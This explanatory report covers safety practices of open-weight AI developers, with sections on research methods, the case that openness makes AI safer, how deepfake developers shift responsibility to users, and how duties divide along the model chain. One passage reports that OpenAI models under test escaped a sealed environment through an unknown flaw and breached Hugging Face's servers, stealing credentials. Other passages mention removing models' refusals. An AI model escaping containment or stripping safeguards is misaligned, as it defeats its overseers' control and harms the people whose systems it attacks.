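# Safety Concerns and Practices of Open-Source AI Developers

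## Open-source AI developers and how their safety work is studied

Open-source AI developers are people and organisations that publish AI models for anyone to download, run and change. They mainly publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training to store what the model learns. A few of these developers train models from scratch at great expense. Many more take an existing model, train it a little further and share the result. Their safety work is everything they do to prevent a model from causing harm, including choosing its training data and deciding whether to release it.

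Most open-source AI developers share their work on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models, datasets and small demonstration apps. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) counted 3,030,698 public model repositories there as of 2 September 2026. A repository is a folder of files with its own page, and some developers open a new one for every version, so the number of distinct models is lower. There are far fewer contributors than models. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) looked only at language models and traced 505,277 active ones to 90,351 contributors at the end of December 2025.

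The best-known open-source AI developers are large companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, and China's Alibaba, whose Qwen models are now the most common starting point for other people's work. Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot compete with them. Research institutes include Ai2, a non-profit in Seattle that publishes its training data along with its models (Ai2, 2026), and EleutherAI, which began as an online group of volunteers. Individuals mostly adapt, compress and repost models that others have trained. Hugging Face (2026), citing *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025), reports that unaffiliated developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025.

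About half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. A study of typical developers would therefore include almost none of the people who make the most widely used models.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

An open-weight model has public weights that anyone can download, run and modify. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its code, information about its training data and a licence that allows free use. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on its developer's computers, and people can use it only through the developer's service. An open developer is anyone who publishes weights, whether they trained the model from scratch or adapted someone else's.

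People often use "open source" more loosely, for any downloadable model. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that a model can be publicly available without being meaningfully open. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, treat release as a gradient and list the parts of a system separately: weights, code, datasets, documentation, licence, infrastructure and the product itself. A developer can open some of these parts and withhold the rest, which limits what outsiders can check. With the weights alone, a researcher can test how a model behaves and retrain it, but has to guess what was in the training data.

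### From first training to finished product

For a model in the Qwen family, Alibaba picks the data, runs the training, teaches the model to refuse some requests and writes the licence. It also writes the model card, which describes the model's uses, training, test results and limits. Alibaba controls everything until it uploads the model. Afterwards, it controls its official page and any version it serves itself, while Hugging Face controls the copy on its own servers.

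A doctor in Lisbon, say, now downloads the model and fine-tunes it by training it further on medical questions in Portuguese. She decides what the model learns next, and she may weaken its refusals without meaning to, since researchers have found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can do that. She will probably upload an adapter, a small file that loads on top of the original weights, rather than a whole new model. In one tally by Hugging Face, 94,320 of the 134,553 models derived from Qwen were adapters. A hobbyist then compresses her version so that it runs on a cheaper machine.

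A software company in Brazil builds a chatbot for clinics on the compressed version. The company is a downstream developer, someone who builds a product or a new model on a model made by others. It writes the chatbot's standing instructions, adds filters, and keeps the user accounts and logs. Clinic staff control only what they type, but a staff member who downloads the model at home controls all of it.

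People along this chain don't have to tell those further up what they have done, and they often know little about what was done before them. Only 27.9% of the producers whom Ajibode and colleagues surveyed had traced a model further back than its immediate parent. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that each additional person in the chain could introduce harmful behaviour and makes it harder to establish who should be held responsible when harm occurs.

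### What sets open release apart

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month at the time of their paper. Deleting the official copy would make the model harder to find, but existing copies would still work.

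Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Safeguards against harmful use are either outside the model, such as filters on questions and answers, or inside it, such as trained refusals. People who run the model themselves can leave the filters off. Trained refusals take more work to remove, but Casper and colleagues hold that enough further training will undo them in any model, so developers can at best make removal harder. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under one common label for models with their refusals removed, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Closed models are also vulnerable to manipulative prompts, but their developers can fix them for every user at once.

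Finally, nobody can centrally monitor the use of an open-weight model, because its developer can't see what happens on other people's machines. Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts. It could do so because every request passes through a service it oversees.

The largest open models, however, are expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the graphics processors needed for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost $200,000 or more in early 2025. Many people therefore rent access from a hosting company, which can monitor and block its customers. The gap in monitoring is widest for small models, some of which run on a personal computer, and for people who can afford to run large models themselves.

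For these reasons, open developers do most of their safety work before release. They can run safety evaluations, which test whether a model can or will do something harmful. They can do red teaming, which means trying to make the model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Since strangers will modify the model, developers can also run a tampering evaluation, which tests what the model can do after someone has weakened its safeguards. Staged release gives a few parties access first and widens access as evidence comes in, which restores some of the chance to correct mistakes. How much of this work a model needs depends partly on its marginal risk, the risk its release adds beyond that of existing models and tools.

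### How researchers study these developers

Much of this work happens on private machines and in internal meetings. Researchers can study it in four ways: surveys, interviews, reviews of published documents, and mining (automatically collecting data from public repositories).

Of the four, only surveys can show how common a belief or an unpublished habit is, and only if the right people answer. No known survey has asked a random sample of open developers about safety work. Ajibode and colleagues come closest, with a survey on documentation, the tracing of models' origins, and governance. Of their 90,351 contributors, 5,981 had a public email address on a linked GitHub profile. The researchers drew 592 of these at random and got 35 replies. They had chosen that sample size to get a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence, which would have required nearly everyone to answer.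 With 35 replies, the margin at that confidence is about 22 points, even if those who replied resemble those who did not. The researchers then approached 105 recently active developers, got 15 more replies and pooled the two groups, so the final 50 are not a random sample.

Larger surveys exist, but they cover other groups of people. The 8,400 respondents to GitHub's *Seven years of open source* were visitors to open-source software repositories. GitHub (2024) asked only those who contribute to AI projects about safety and ethics practices, and 74% of respondents had never contributed to one. Mozilla surveyed more than 950 developers in 2026, mainly about adopting open models. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group, collected 110 responses about safety for 2024, which Spisak, Greco and colleagues summarised. All the responses came from the group's own member organisations, and about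 half came from large companies.

Interviews are better than document counts for learning why developers act as they do. A developer can explain that she skipped a test because she had no computer time left, or because she assumed that the original developer had run it. But researchers can't tell from interviews how many others did the same. The 17 developers in *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025), a study of how people document generative models, all lived in the United States or the EU, and the recruiters on Hugging Face sought out makers of popular models. Some researchers combine methods to address this limitation. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, followed 16 interviews with a survey of 86 practitioners and compared both with 874 recorded incidents.

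In a documentation review, researchers record what developers' published reports and model cards contain and what they omit. The method does not depend on developers responding, and anyone can repeat it. Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards this way in 2025. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 in 2024, a sample so large that the work resembles data mining.

Developers may do safety work that their documents don't mention. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much training data a developer filtered out, even where filtering took place. Some information is also recorded where readers don't expect it. Ajibode and colleagues found that the people who publish models and the people who reuse them disagree about where most kinds of information belong. Readers can just as easily credit developers with work they didn't do, because a claim that a model is safe or lawful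 is not evidence that anyone tested it.

Mining is the only method that can cover a whole platform. Longpre and colleagues, for example, analysed 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. But it finds only what developers have made public, and small choices in the search greatly affect the results. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face for mentions of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. They then sorted 3,332 records by hand and found that 1,764 were irrelevant or not in English. Most of the false hits came from the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. Their search would also have missed any developer who met the law's requirements without naming it.

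Even simple counts depend on the definition. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" is included. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* notes that download figures miss private deployments and copies hosted elsewhere.

| Study | Year | Method | Sample | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spisak and colleagues | 2024 | Survey | 110 responses | AI Alliance member organisations |
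| Liang and colleagues | 2024 | Documentation review | 32,111 model cards | Models on Hugging Face |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 2025 | Documentation review | 100 model cards | Models on Hugging Face |
| Gao and colleagues | 2025 | Interviews, survey, incident analysis | 16 interviews, 86 responses, 874 incidents | Downstream developers |
| *Navigating Uncertainties* | 2025 | Interviews | 17 developers | Publishers of generative models in the US or EU |
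| Longpre and colleagues | 2025 | Mining | 851,000 models | Hugging Face downloads, June 2020 to August 2025 |
| Ajibode and colleagues | 2026 | Survey | 50 producers, 95 reusers | Language-model publishers on Hugging Face; GitHub developers who reuse models |
| Mojica-Hanke and colleagues | 2026 | Mining | About 5.5 million repositories | Public models, datasets and apps on Hugging Face |

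## The view that open release makes AI safer

Supporters of this view argue that a model many people can examine, test and repair will end up safer than one that only its maker can see. They also think it safer for many organisations to have capable AI than for a few to control it. Advocates of open-source software have long said much the same about code. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 1,800 people signed a statement in October 2023 calling openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety.

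### The July 2026 letter

The most prominent recent statement of the view is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. It had 25 signatories at its launch (Lichtenberg, 2026) and more than 270 by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face, Mistral and EleutherAI. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both offer mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

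Fortune (2026) reported that the companies were addressing the US government, which was then at odds with AI executives over a possible ban on Chinese models. Most of the letter is about competition and cost. The companies discuss safety in two of its ten paragraphs, first conceding that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

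The signatories still argue for release. They say that outsiders can examine open models, find their faults and build safeguards, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers'. They add that closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that if the world relies on a handful of them, each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories cite no studies, and they hedge their main claim by saying that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

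Many of the signatories profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Together AI and Fireworks AI charge for hosting them. This makes the number of signatures weak evidence for the argument, but it is no reason to reject the argument.

### Inspection and safety research

Researchers inspect a model by running it on many inputs, studying its internal activity, or retraining it to see what changes, because nobody can read its weights like source code and find the part that produces dangerous advice. Users of a closed model can send it inputs, and sometimes retrain it through a paid service, but they can't study its internal activity.

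François and colleagues give Gemma Scope as an example of what access allows. This set of tools splits the internal activity of Google's open Gemma 2 models into features people can try to interpret. Another example is testing filters for harmful text, which usually calculate how likely a text is to be harmful and block anything above a cut-off. Testers need those probabilities to work out average precision, a standard score that covers every possible cut-off, and some closed services withhold them.

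*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov et al., 2024) lists safety work that openness has already made possible. Researchers have searched public training datasets for toxic text. Meta released Llama Guard, a model that screens questions and answers for harmful content. Researchers have also shown that fine-tuning can efficiently make a model safer or remove its safeguards, so their publications help people trying to do either.

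Some of these benefits require releasing more than a model's weights. Eiras and colleagues generally use "open source" to mean that the data and every other part of the system are public, whereas the companies defend releasing weights in their letter. Eiras and colleagues classified the training code and training data of Meta's Llama 3 as closed, which means outsiders can't search that data for toxic text.

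François and colleagues reported on the Columbia Convening, a November 2024 meeting in San Francisco where Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. The paper's co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. The paper treats safety as a property of a whole system at least as much as of the model inside it. Whether a clinic's chatbot gives harmful advice, for example, depends on its instructions, its filters and the people who check its answers, as well as on its weights. Many people besides the original developer can therefore make such a system safer. The participants wanted them to do this work in public, with shared tools that others can audit and adapt to their own languages and cultures.

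They acknowledged that few safety tests covered images, sound or languages other than English, and that AI agents had weak defences against hidden instructions that hijack them. Safety tools also often duplicated one another or failed to work together. This mattered most for people using open models, because most closed services come with some filters built in.

### Tools for defenders

François and colleagues also quote officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who say security specialists generally agree that publishing security tools does more good than harm. Attackers often get hold of such tools anyway. The signatories of the July letter apply the same reasoning to AI models, and Hugging Face had published an example eight days earlier.

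That month an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent carried out the whole attack, and the security team had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. The team wanted to use AI for this, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The closed models they tried first, which included Claude Opus and Fable according to CBS News, blocked the requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

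The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They finished the job in hours, when it would usually take days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left Hugging Face's systems. A few days later, OpenAI identified the attacker as its own models. OpenAI had been testing them in a sealed environment, and they got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

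The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control. It also supports the letter's warning about closed models, since the attack began inside a closed developer's tests. It is weaker evidence for open release in general. A closed developer could offer verified security teams a less restricted model, although they would still have to send their data off-site. GLM-5.2 was also as available to intruders as to defenders. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, drew the narrower lesson that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack. It added that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

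### Spreading power

One worry is that a dominant closed model would be a single point of failure. A fault in it would affect everyone who relies on it, and they might have nothing to switch to. Eiras and colleagues extend the argument to far more capable future AI. They think open release would help maintain a balance of power and reduce the risk of a catastrophe that threatens humanity's existence, though they call the debate about such systems highly speculative.

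Publishing a model's weights widens access to it more than control over how models are made. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that companies develop most large models, both open and closed, and that these companies' choices of data and methods shape whatever others build on top. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) add in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that few people have the computing power to participate fully, and that large companies can use selective openness to entrench their position. Participants at a cross-sector workshop they ran disagreed over whether openness is enough in itself or does good only under the right governance.

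### Marginal risk

Supporters answer many warnings about misuse by appealing to marginal risk. They ask what a malicious person could already do with closed models, search engines and existing software, and what obstacles would remain even with better information.

Eiras and colleagues work through a list of threats in this way. They argue that the hard part of making and using biological or nuclear weapons is obtaining materials, equipment and a means of delivery, which governments already restrict. Most of the useful information, they say, is in books and papers. They still ask researchers who build specialised biology models to limit access where possible. For fraud and disinformation, they point to existing defences against large campaigns. They conclude that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. They urge developers and hosting platforms to adopt rigorous release and access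 policies, but they don't want developers to be liable when others misuse a model, unless the developers designed it to encourage misuse.

Their 2024 judgement that open models added little risk of cyberattacks is out of date. They based it partly on seeing no evidence that AI could discover previously unknown flaws, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models exploited such a flaw on their way to Hugging Face's servers. Anyone able to run an open model with that skill could use it without a provider monitoring them. How much risk this adds depends on how easily attackers can get the same help from closed models. Smith and colleagues cite research suggesting that many harms come from capable AI being widely available, whether or not it is open.

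Comparing a new model with what is already available can also mislead when developers do it one release at a time. Each open model becomes part of what the next is compared with, so the next one seems to add little, even though a series of releases can add up to a large change that nobody assessed. The argument doesn't support releasing a model that is clearly more capable than anything already available.

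### Why developers open their models

Developers talking about their own projects give different reasons for open release than companies do in open letters written to persuade governments. Linåker, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects, mostly for 30 to 60 minutes. They started from a list of 250 popular language models on Hugging Face, then added community projects the list had missed.

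Five of the projects belonged to companies or their offshoots: Meta, Ant Group, Hugging Face, Cohere Labs and SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai financial group. Five came from research institutes and public bodies: Ai2, the Beijing Academy of AI, AI Singapore, the National Library of Norway and the German consortium OpenGPT-X. The other four came from EleutherAI, the BigScience Workshop, the Polish non-profit SpeakLeash and Masakhane, which works on African languages.

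The commercial motives were reputation and reach. A developer at SCB 10X said that if a company keeps its model to itself, "no one will know how good your model is". The Beijing Academy uses openness to recruit people who might otherwise go into industry. Meta wants Llama on as many devices as possible, from phones to medical equipment, but keeps some control through its licence. The licence sets naming rules for derived models and requires very large users to get special permission. Ant Group's developer could not apply for it from mainland China.

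Developers with scientific motives were often responding to work that another developer had not fully released. EleutherAI, BigScience and OpenGPT-X set out to recreate OpenAI's early GPT models in a form that others could study and reproduce. Ant Group's team did the same with DeepSeek's R1, because DeepSeek had published the weights without the training data or software.

Other developers acted on principle. The National Library of Norway releases whatever it legally can because the public pays for its work. OpenGPT-X wanted to give something back after using 800,000 hours of publicly funded processor time. Several teams wanted AI that works in languages the big companies had neglected. AI Singapore describes its models as public infrastructure and does not want one company or country to hold all the benefits of AI, a position close to the letter's argument about power. Motives also overlapped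 within projects. SCB 10X, for example, wanted to build a model that was useful to all Thai people and to make a name for itself.

Linåker and colleagues report no project that opened its model to make AI safer. The developers they interviewed said little about safety, which they call striking. The Beijing Academy's developer said the team compares a new model's performance with that of other open models and publishes it if the results are good. There was some safety work, such as SpeakLeash's survey on toxic language, which gathered more than 60,000 responses to build datasets for recognising such language.

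The interview guide covered collaboration, motives and governance, so developers may have had safety reasons that nobody asked about. But people tend to present their work in a good light, and anyone who thought of openness as a safety measure could have said so when asked about motives. The sample favours successful, well-known projects, and one of the four researchers works at Hugging Face. Open release could make AI safer whatever the developers intended, but the evidence suggests that any safety benefit is mostly a by-product.

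The projects had five forms of organisation:

| Form | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | The company |
| One research institute | Ai2, AI Singapore, Beijing Academy of AI | The institute, with some influence from partners and donors |
| Several organisations | OpenGPT-X | Ten partners, under a grant agreement |
| Community project with a non-profit sponsor | EleutherAI, SpeakLeash | A core team, while volunteers run projects of their own |
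| Community project with a company sponsor | BigScience | Working groups of more than 1,000 volunteers, with the final say at Hugging Face |

Even in the community projects, a small group made the main decisions, and most outsiders joined only after release. Linåker and colleagues found relatively little open collaboration during post-training, when developers teach a model to refuse requests and test its safety. Outsiders therefore tend to scrutinize a model after its developer can no longer withdraw it.

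### Inspection and repair in practice

Open release helps find faults only if people inspect the model, and most models have few users and get very little attention. A popular model may get close attention for a while, but Linåker and colleagues cite earlier research in which users gathered around a model when it came out, then moved on to newer ones. Maintainers mostly work on improving performance and give fixing faults a lower priority.

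When people do examine open releases, they can find problems that developers then fix. Ai2 found a bug in how PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training models, shuffled numbers. Another team described the same bug in a public report, and an Ai2 developer recalled that a fix followed in about 48 hours. Outside researchers also studied "glitch tokens", odd strings of text that make a model fail in repeatable ways, and traced some of the failures to strings that rarely appeared in the training data. Such explanations are much easier to check when that data is public. Ai2 used the finding to improve its own models. Both discoveries concerned reliability, however, rather than misuse.

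The signatories of the letter would reply that outsiders can't detect some failures of closed models. People also focus on the most widely used models, where an accidental fault would do the most damage. This helps less against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can pick an obscure model that nobody has examined. The signatories ask governments to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, which would make finding faults depend less on chance.

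Repairing an open-weight model is harder than repairing software such as PyTorch, whose users generally want the fix. If a developer discovers that a model has a dangerous ability and publishes a safer version, people who want that ability will keep the old one. Eiras and colleagues count this against open models, though they expect attackers to lose interest in old models as better ones appear, since the best are often closed and monitored. But an attacker may prefer a slightly weaker model that nobody monitors, and the argument fails if open models catch up with closed ones. In 2025, François and colleagues already described open models as nearly level with the leading closed models.

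Eiras and colleagues also point out that closed developers can't always recall a model. An early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of the company's models, and some customers run closed models on their own premises, but these cases are exceptions.

A better reply, based on the Columbia Convening's account of safety as a property of systems, is that people can replace the safeguards around a model even when nobody can replace every copy of the model. If someone finds a new way to extract dangerous advice, the company that runs a clinic's chatbot can update its filters the same day. The company can also stay on a version it has tested, whereas an update to a closed service may change the model's behaviour overnight. This protects people whose software comes from a company that wants it to be safe, but not someone running the bare model at home, who has no filter to update.

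## The view that responsibility lies with the people who use a model

On this view, a person who uses a model to hurt someone is responsible for the harm, and the developer who published the model is not. Developers can hold this view without believing that openness makes AI safer. They may accept that some people will misuse their work and still think they did nothing wrong by sharing it.

### A study of deepfake developers

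*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) examines how open-source developers reason about misuse. The researchers interviewed 11 people from a project that makes software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's face replaces another's. They chose deepfakes as an extreme case. The company Deeptrace found in 2019 that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography.

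The interviewees wrote and tested code, helped users, moderated discussions, or made deepfakes as a hobby or for a living. All identified as men, and most lived in the United States or Europe. Most interviews were video calls of about an hour. The researchers sorted the transcripts by theme and also watched discussions in the project's chat rooms and on GitHub, where the project keeps its code.

The researchers picked this project because its leaders had publicly opposed misuse, and one of those leaders posted the invitation to take part. The interviewees may therefore have thought more about misuse than other deepfake developers have. The project also shares software for swapping faces, not a general-purpose model.

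### The developers' arguments

In *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source*, Ehmke groups the developers' justifications into four types and asks whether they are "comforting fictions", but some of them have more merit than that.

Several developers said their licence left them no choice. The project uses the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run the code for any purpose, a right that free-software advocates call Freedom 0. Widder recounts in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* that the Free Software Foundation opposes even licence terms against using software for torture. The foundation argues that nobody could enforce such terms, and that other developers would want to forbid other things, such as war or meat production, until nobody could keep track of the rules and people went back to proprietary software.

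But developers choose their licences. One leader who complained of having no control had helped choose the project's licence. The leaders' choice was effectively permanent, because changing the licence would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors. Ehmke, who helps lead a movement for licences that forbid harmful uses, told Widder that company lawyers care a great deal about licence terms, even if anonymous users ignore them. A model with a licence that forbids harmful uses would not be strictly open-source, though its weights could still be public. Freedom 0 limits only what a licence can forbid, so a developer who respects it can still refuse to add a feature, help a user or publish at all.

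Others argued that openness makes safeguards pointless. The leaders had discussed a filter to block pornographic images and a watermark to identify videos as fake, but many interviewees expected users to delete the code. One leader thought a filter would make things worse because someone would publish a copy without it, and users would move to that copy, away from the moderators and rules that discouraged abuse.

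Another interviewee disagreed. He said that people who want to make such pornography mostly care about the result, not how the software works, so a filter would stop many of them. But only one skilled person has to remove a filter and share the unfiltered model, and people have already shared thousands of models on Hugging Face with their refusals removed. A removable safeguard therefore works best when the altered version is hard to find, which depends largely on the sites that host it.

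Some interviewees compared their software to paint or Photoshop, whose makers nobody blames for what customers create. This argument suits tools with many harmless uses, because the user usually knows whom a picture shows and whether that person agreed, while the developer knows neither. The argument is much weaker for a tool built around one harmful use. *Statement on the motion by the FDP parliamentary group* (Pawelec, 2025), a submission to a German state parliament, describes DeepNude, a 2019 app that digitally undressed women in photographs. Its makers had trained it on images of women's bodies, and it didn't work on men.

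Most tools fall somewhere in between. The philosopher Bruno Latour argued that an object's design invites some uses and makes others harder. Some interviewees relied on a similar idea when they said misuse was limited because convincing deepfakes took skill, effort and expensive hardware. If difficulty deters misuse, making the software easier to use encourages it, and the project's leaders were trying to make the software easier to use and its output more realistic.

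Finally, many said that someone else would build the technology anyway. One leader, discussing a likely attempt to influence an election with the project's software, said the people behind it would otherwise have used another app. This argument applies the idea of marginal risk to one's own work. When an equally good tool is easy to find, withdrawing yours will inconvenience honest users and barely slow down those who would misuse it.

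However, if every developer says this about the others, nobody takes responsibility for what they produce together. Widder and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Chandler, who holds that societies can abandon even entrenched technologies if they have the political will. They add that for deepfakes, many uncoordinated developers, companies and states would need to share that will. The argument also addresses only whether to quit, and doesn't justify making a tool better than its rivals, because people who misuse it would not otherwise have had the improvement. The interviewees conceded that stopping might delay the technology, and a delay would give lawmakers and potential victims time to prepare.

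Some of the leaders also thought that spreading deepfakes would protect the public by teaching people to distrust video. That distrust might make a fake political speech less convincing, but it does little to protect a woman in a fake sexual video, which can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### Harm from construction and harm from use

Widder and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Implementation harm comes from faults in a system's code, algorithm or data, which developers can fix without changing what the system is for. Use harm comes from what someone does with a system that works as its makers intended, so better code won't prevent it.

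As an example of the first kind, one interviewee described a closed face-swapping app in which someone had hidden a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. In an open project, other people could have read the code, found the program and traced it to whoever added it. But when someone uses working deepfake software to make non-consensual pornography, there is no fault in the code to find.

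Open-source licences grant the rights to inspect, run, copy and change software. Inspection makes developers more accountable for faults, but the other rights help harmful uses spread, and outsiders have no comparable way to see what users are doing.

This distinction narrows the case that openness makes AI safer. The faults that Ai2 and outside researchers found in open releases were in how the models were built, and fixing such faults makes a model work better for everyone, including people who misuse it. The two kinds of harm overlap, however. Refusals that are easy to remove are a weakness in how the developer built the model, but they matter mainly because of what people do after removing them.

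### What the contributors did about misuse

Despite their arguments, the project's leaders tried to discourage harmful uses. They published a statement that the software was for ethical purposes and not for swapping faces without consent. They refused to give technical help to anyone making pornography and banned people who asked. Even discussing sexual content on the chat server could lead to an immediate ban. One leader said he had no objection to pornography itself, but supported a complete ban on requests for help with it because moderators could not tell who had consented.

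Many interviewees were motivated by concern about consent, and one asked himself whether he would show a video to his mother. They also wanted to protect the project's reputation. Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had put its page behind a login, and Discord, the chat service, had banned some of its members. GitHub required a code of conduct before it would remove the login. One leader said he would not feel "particularly bad" if someone misused the software, but that it would bother him if the result went viral under the project's name.

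The leaders complained that a rival project linked to a pornography site for technical support but did not face the same restrictions. Vice reported such a link at DeepFaceLab, an open-source tool whose GitHub page sent people who wanted to learn the software to a site for non-consensual deepfake pornography.

Widder and colleagues write that the project's efforts had clear effects, but their main evidence is that users thought the leaders were doing all they could. Nobody measured whether misuse fell. People who kept quiet about their purpose could still get help, and anyone could use the software without asking. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from automatic crash reports. He tried not to read those details, because he wanted to use the reports to improve the software.

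### Whether working for a company makes a difference

Companies often have more control over how people use their products than open-source developers do. One interviewee noted that some deepfake apps process photos on the company's servers, where the company can filter out nude pictures. Companies can also turn customers away. Google, for example, decided not to renew a contract with the US military after employees objected that its AI could improve the targeting of drone strikes.

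Among the people in the study who made deepfakes for a living, one ran a marketing firm and followed the standards he had learned as a photojournalist. Another turned down requests for pornography by telling clients it might be illegal. These professionals also depended on their reputations to attract business, so refusing to make pornography could be in their interest.

The University of Tübingen's *Decent deepfakes?* (2024) describes how Maria Pawelec, an ethics researcher, interviewed professional developers about their beliefs, their awareness of the effects of deepfakes, and the part ethics plays in their daily work. According to her 2025 statement to the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, large providers of image generators often filter requests, and sometimes the pictures too, but many other providers allow sexual deepfakes or even advertise them. In 2024, websites that specialise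 in them charged from €2 for a short subscription to €380 for a year. Most briefly told customers that the person shown must have agreed, but did nothing to check.

The operators of those websites pass responsibility to users just as the volunteers did, although they run the software themselves and could refuse a request. Working for a company therefore doesn't reliably change the reasoning. It gives developers more ways to prevent misuse, but whether they use them seems to depend on what they sell and what they could lose. Even a company loses control of its product once people download it. DeepNude's developers withdrew the app after critical news coverage brought hundreds of thousands of downloads, but Pawelec reports that versions are still circulating.

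### What researchers thought in 2022

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked people who study language technology whether it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. Of those who took a side, 59% agreed, including 74% of women and 53% of men. On average, respondents guessed that 57% of their colleagues would agree, close to the actual figure.

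The survey ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It drew on 327 active researchers, about 5% of the group it aimed to represent. Of these, 73% worked in academia and 58% were in the United States, a larger share than among members of the field's main professional association. The people who ran the survey conceded that the question was vague, since respondents had to decide for themselves what "easily" meant. The question also covered any public release, open or closed.

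In the same survey, only 25% of respondents agreed that better data and more accurate models could in principle solve the main ethical problems of current systems. Most, like Widder and colleagues, therefore saw problems that fixing a model would not solve. But only 41% wanted governments to regulate language technology, fewer than saw an ethical duty not to release easily misused systems.

### Dividing the duties

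Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) divide responsibility among everyone who builds, adapts, hosts or serves an open model, rather than placing it on the developer or the user alone. They wrote their guidance, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, after it and GitHub ran a workshop in April 2024 for people from industry, universities and civil society.

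The guidance lists 15 measures for preventing, detecting and responding to harm, and who should lead each. Developers who train and publish a model have a leading role in 12, including filtering training data, testing for misuse and releasing models in stages. Companies that build apps have a leading role in six, and hosting sites in five. People who adapt models have a leading role in only one, adding safety measures suited to a particular use, and they share it with companies that build apps. They have a secondary role in several others, such as safety testing.

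That is a small share of responsibility for people who can undo much of the original developer's safety work. Srikumar and colleagues recognise that adapting a model could introduce new risks, and suggest that policymakers may need to pay closer attention to adaptation as it matures. But someone who adapts a model may be a hobbyist working alone with no budget for testing, so giving adapters the same duties as Meta would make little sense.

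The guidance also distinguishes carelessness from deliberate misuse. A company that leaves out filters because it doesn't know it needs them may benefit from better instructions and free tools. Someone who removes filters on purpose will ignore the instructions, so society also needs defences outside the model, such as security at biology laboratories.

When several parties share duties, each can assume that another has done the work. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for better communication along the chain, but their guidance is voluntary. Developers already disagree about who should document a model, and some use model cards to pass legal duties to users.

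### Who could have stopped one case of abuse

Suppose a company publishes an image model. A stranger fine-tunes it on sexual images and on photographs of a teacher, then uploads the result to a hosting site under her name. One of her former students downloads it, makes sexual pictures of her on his own computer and posts them on a social network, all without her consent.

Srikumar and colleagues discuss this kind of abuse, and their measures give most of the people and companies involved something to do:

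| Who | Before the pictures exist | After she complains |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Filter sexual images out of the training data, test what fine-tuning can restore, build in a watermark | Stop offering the model, though existing copies still work |
| Person who fine-tuned it | Not make or share this version | Delete the upload |
| Hosting site | Forbid such models and check uploads | Remove the model, suspend the account |
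| Former student | Not make the pictures | Delete them |
| Social network | Prepare to detect such pictures | Remove them and limit their spread |

The former student and the stranger are most to blame, since both knew what they were doing. The stranger can't rely on the developers' arguments, because a model made to produce sexual pictures of one woman is not a neutral tool, and it is hard to claim that someone else would have made it anyway.

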